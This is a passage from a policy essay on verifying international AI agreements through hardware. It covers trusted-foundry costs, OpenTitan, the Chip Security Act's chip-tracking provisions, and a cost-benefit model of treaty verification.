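The Defense Logistics Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) lists $33.3 million for the programme in 2013, $34.7 million in 2014 and $27.2 million in 2015. The manufacturing contracts are much larger. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* reports the third consecutive ten-year contract with the business that began at IBM. Washington Technology's *IBM awarded $576M DOD chip manufacturing contract* (2024) describes a separate ten-year contract for a secure supply chain. The programme is still buying chips, and HigherGov (2026) lists a one-year order worth up to $26.5 million.

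These sums show that a government will pay for years to be able to trust its own chips. They don't show how much that trust costs, because the contracts also cover the ordinary cost of making the chips.

The programme also had the problems of a small customer that needs special treatment. GAO found that the Defense Department has very little influence on the commercial chip market. IBM sold its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and members at a U.S. House hearing worried that the department's only US-based supplier of leading-edge chips now belonged to a foreign-owned company. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that the one trusted factory could make nothing finer than 32 nanometres. Commercial factories had reached 10 nanometres by then.

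The government wanted to use ordinary commercial factories instead and rely on technical checks of the chips. That would spread the factory's cost over far more customers. But according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, the Defense Department said it couldn't plan the change until someone had proved that the new method protected chips at least as well as the old one.

A rival has little reason to accept security clearances that the US government gave to its own suppliers. The programme is better evidence for cross-checking, in which each side needs to trust only the chips it supplies. A domestic factory several generations behind may be good enough for that purpose.

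### OpenTitan

With an open-source design, many users can share the one-off costs. Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched OpenTitan with several partners in 2019, and anyone may use or inspect its design. Its main purpose is to make sure a computer starts with genuine software, a function that has commercial value even without a treaty. Part of the work that rivals would need is therefore already paid for.

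Aarne and Petrie think projects like this could produce much safer hardware than ordinary commercial development, where companies hurry to release new chips and buyers can't judge how secure the chips are. They add that such projects usually have little money, but that governments and philanthropists could easily fund them. If adapting OpenTitan for rivals cost $20 million, for example, ten governments could pay $2 million each. An eleventh could use the result without paying, so each government has some reason to wait for the others.

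An open design may still contain a weakness that nobody has noticed. Aarne and Petrie give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers that many people suspect the National Security Agency deliberately weakened. They suggest an international review in which the designers justify every choice, but acknowledge that the most suspicious states may insist on starting again with a joint design.

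Starting again would mean paying the one-off costs a second time, but a second $20 million design, spread over a million AI chips, would add only $20 to the cost of each. The delay might be a more serious objection than the money.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips there in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a way to detect such smuggling, which could be a location tracker, an inspection or an inventory check.

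The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. The last committee chairman who had to approve the Act did so on December 3, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress still had to pass the whole defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

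Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 with the original.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Companies must report signs of diversion or tampering | Rule due within 180 days | Rule due within one year |
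| Government assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Government requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore not be required until four years after the Act becomes law, if ever. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random, so a smuggler who knew the date could bring the chips back for the inspection.

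The industry's main objection was that the technology might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It added that rushing complex and costly features into law could damage global trust in American chips. Industry groups also pointed out that some data centres have no internet connection, so chips there couldn't answer a tracking signal.

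The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the company's chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account. But on November 30 it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its software to verify where their chips are. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

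Estimates of the cost are also low, though they cover different things:

- IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system that times signals between chips and trusted servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.
- The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expects the government to spend $12 million over about five years, mainly on ten extra employees. It expects companies that don't need an export licence to spend less than $214 million a year on supplying information. It doesn't estimate what licence holders would pay to install the mechanisms, because the law doesn't class licence conditions as mandates.
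- Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, compared signal timing with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. The researchers recommend signal timing with a small number of inspections in addition.

Some companies expect to profit from the Act. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies predict more sales, faster export approvals and access to new markets. Ammann and Dalrymple make the same argument, but it is still a prediction.

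Nvidia launched its tracking software in 2025 but announced the requirement only when Congress was about to act and a scandal had forced its chief executive to answer questions about smuggling. That fits the view that sellers wait for a rule before adopting the technology, even when it is ready and cheap.

The Act would provide only a small part of the information rivals need. A tracker reports where a chip is but can't show what it computes, and Infobae notes that the Act wouldn't let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to have a valid licence to operate. A foreign owner would then need much stronger evidence that the licensing mechanism did nothing else, because whoever controlled it could shut down the owner's data centre.

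### When a treaty is worth its overhead

For two rival governments, the test is whether each expects to be better off with a verified treaty than without one. Let *G* be what a government gains in a year if both sides comply, and *L* what it loses if it complies and the other side cheats. Let *p* be its confidence that the other side will comply, and *C* the yearly cost of verification. Joining is worthwhile when

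*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*.

This is the condition from the prisoner's dilemma, where *G* was 2 points, with the cost of verification added.

Suppose a government and its companies spend $200 billion a year on AI computing. They would gain $100 billion from a treaty that works, mostly by avoiding accidents and a wasteful race, and lose $400 billion if the other side cheated. Without verification, the government is 70 percent confident that the other side will comply, so it expects to lose $50 billion (70 − 120) and refuses the treaty. If verification raises its confidence to 95 percent, it expects to gain $75 billion (95 − 20), before the cost of verification. If verification adds 5 percent to computing spending, it costs $10 billion and leaves a gain of $65 billion. A 20 percent overhead leaves $35 billion, and the treaty stops being worthwhile only when the overhead reaches 37.5 percent.

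Each percentage point of confidence is worth $5 billion here, or 2.5 percent of the computing budget. A system that cut the overhead from 5 to 1 percent would save $8 billion, but a drop in confidence of more than 1.6 points would outweigh the saving. The overhead matters less as the possible loss grows. If betrayal would cost $10 trillion, 95 percent confidence is too low even if verification is free, and the government needs about 99.1 percent to justify the 5 percent overhead.

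Verification raises confidence partly by making cheating unprofitable. Cankaya uses the rule that covert cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the other side would gain $60 billion by cheating and lose $100 billion if caught, inspectors need more than a 60 percent chance of catching it. If it would gain $150 billion, even certain detection wouldn't be enough, and the treaty would need heavier penalties.

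Each government's gain from verification has to exceed its own cost. Suppose the second government also has to pay $10 billion but expects a gain of only $5 billion before that cost. It will refuse, although the two together would be $60 billion better off. The first government could pay it $6 billion a year to join and still keep $59 billion of its own gain. The first government could also offer to supply the monitoring equipment, but the second would have to inspect hardware made by its rival.
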